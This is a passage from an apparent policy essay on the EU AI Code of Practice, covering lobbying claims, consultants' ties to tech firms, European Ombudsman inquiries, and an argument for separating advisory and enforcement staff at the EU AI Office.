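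As the final version of the code approached, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, published by Tech Policy Press, alleged that the Commission had given a few leading US companies private meetings and exclusive access to a late draft. A technology trade group, by contrast, complained that the final code still placed a "disproportionate burden" on developers. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, said that developers had "obtained important concessions" but that the final text protected fundamental rights and copyright, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

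### The contractors and the Ombudsman

The AI Office hired three outside organizations to support the drafting, all with ties to AI companies. Microsoft had chosen Wavestone, a French consultancy, to help French firms adopt its Copilot assistant, and gave it a partner award in 2024, during the drafting. Intellera, an Italian consultancy, belonged to Accenture, which works with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, had large technology companies among its corporate members, which pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year.

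People who dealt with the contractors told Corporate Europe Observatory that the contractors organized meetings and reviewed or summarized written comments for the drafters. With hundreds of participants, whoever writes the summaries has some control over which objections the drafters notice. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest and that the Commission has wide discretion in hiring. He thought it important to know whether the contractors had declared their ties and whether the Commission had checked them. The Commission did not answer the investigators before they published.

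In June 2025 the two campaign groups took the case of Wavestone and Intellera to the Ombudsman (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). The Ombudsman appears not to have published a finding. An earlier case suggests the complaint was serious. In that case, the Ombudsman ruled that the Commission had not adequately considered conflicts of interest when it hired the investment company BlackRock to study environmental rules for banks (Keating, *EU watchdog slams Commission for appointing BlackRock as ESG finance advisor*).

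The Ombudsman opened an inquiry into the content of the code on February 19, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*. The AI Act requires developers to keep information about the energy their models consume, but the code seems to excuse them in some circumstances. A member of the European Parliament asked the Commission to correct this. The Commission replied that it could only decide whether the code as a whole was adequate, as the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* explains.

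The Commission's answer affects more than energy data. If the Commission can only accept or reject the whole code, it may accept a concession to developers in one clause to avoid losing the rest. The AI Office would then have to enforce the Act against companies that had followed a code the Commission had endorsed.

Another inquiry concerns an individual's interests. On September 10, 2026, the Ombudsman began examining the Commission's appointment of Jim Hagemann Snabe as its AI envoy. *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, 2026) reports that Snabe chaired the supervisory board of Siemens, which has a large stake in the AI market, and sat on the boards of an investment fund and a company that supplies power to data centers. Four campaign groups had written to the Commission in June and were still waiting for a reply. The complaint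 is about the envoy, not the AI Office, but the case contrasts sharply with Hogarth's, in which the British government had at least settled the terms of the appointment by the time it was announced.

### Which body needs separate advisers and reviewers more

The FDA's drug center keeps its liaisons to consortia separate from its reviewers. The EU AI Office needs this separation more than the UK AI Security Institute does, because advice from the Office's officials can affect whether a company has broken the law.

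Suppose a developer releases a risky model and invokes a marginal-risk clause because a rival has already released something similar. The AI Office must decide whether the circumstances were exceptional. If the official handling the case had discussed that clause with the developer a few months earlier, the developer could reply that it had done what the official suggested. To act against the company, the official might first have to admit that the advice was unclear. An official who had never spoken to the developer would find the decision easier.

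Courts are only a partial safeguard. A developer can ask the EU's Court of Justice to review a fine, which protects companies if the AI Office is too harsh. But if the office is too lenient, it may continue the dialogue and never open a case, leaving no fine for a court to review.

The best argument for putting the UK institute first is that no official reviews its work afterward to catch the mistake if its testers go easy on a developer they have worked with. But the institute does not license anything, and other testers can examine the same model and disagree. Its specialists are also scarce, so strict separation could leave it without the best person for a test. Instead, it could have a scientist who had not worked with the developer check each report before publication, and disclose any joint research with the company in the report.

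The AI Office is better placed to assign dialogues and enforcement cases to different staff. The Commission says the office has set up the structures it needs for enforcement, though the Commission's public explanation does not mention such a separation. When a case opens, the officials who run the dialogues and the taskforce could hand over their records and answer questions in writing, while other staff decide what to do. Those staff could consult the scientific panel on the technical evidence, since its members are not allowed to have ties to any developer.
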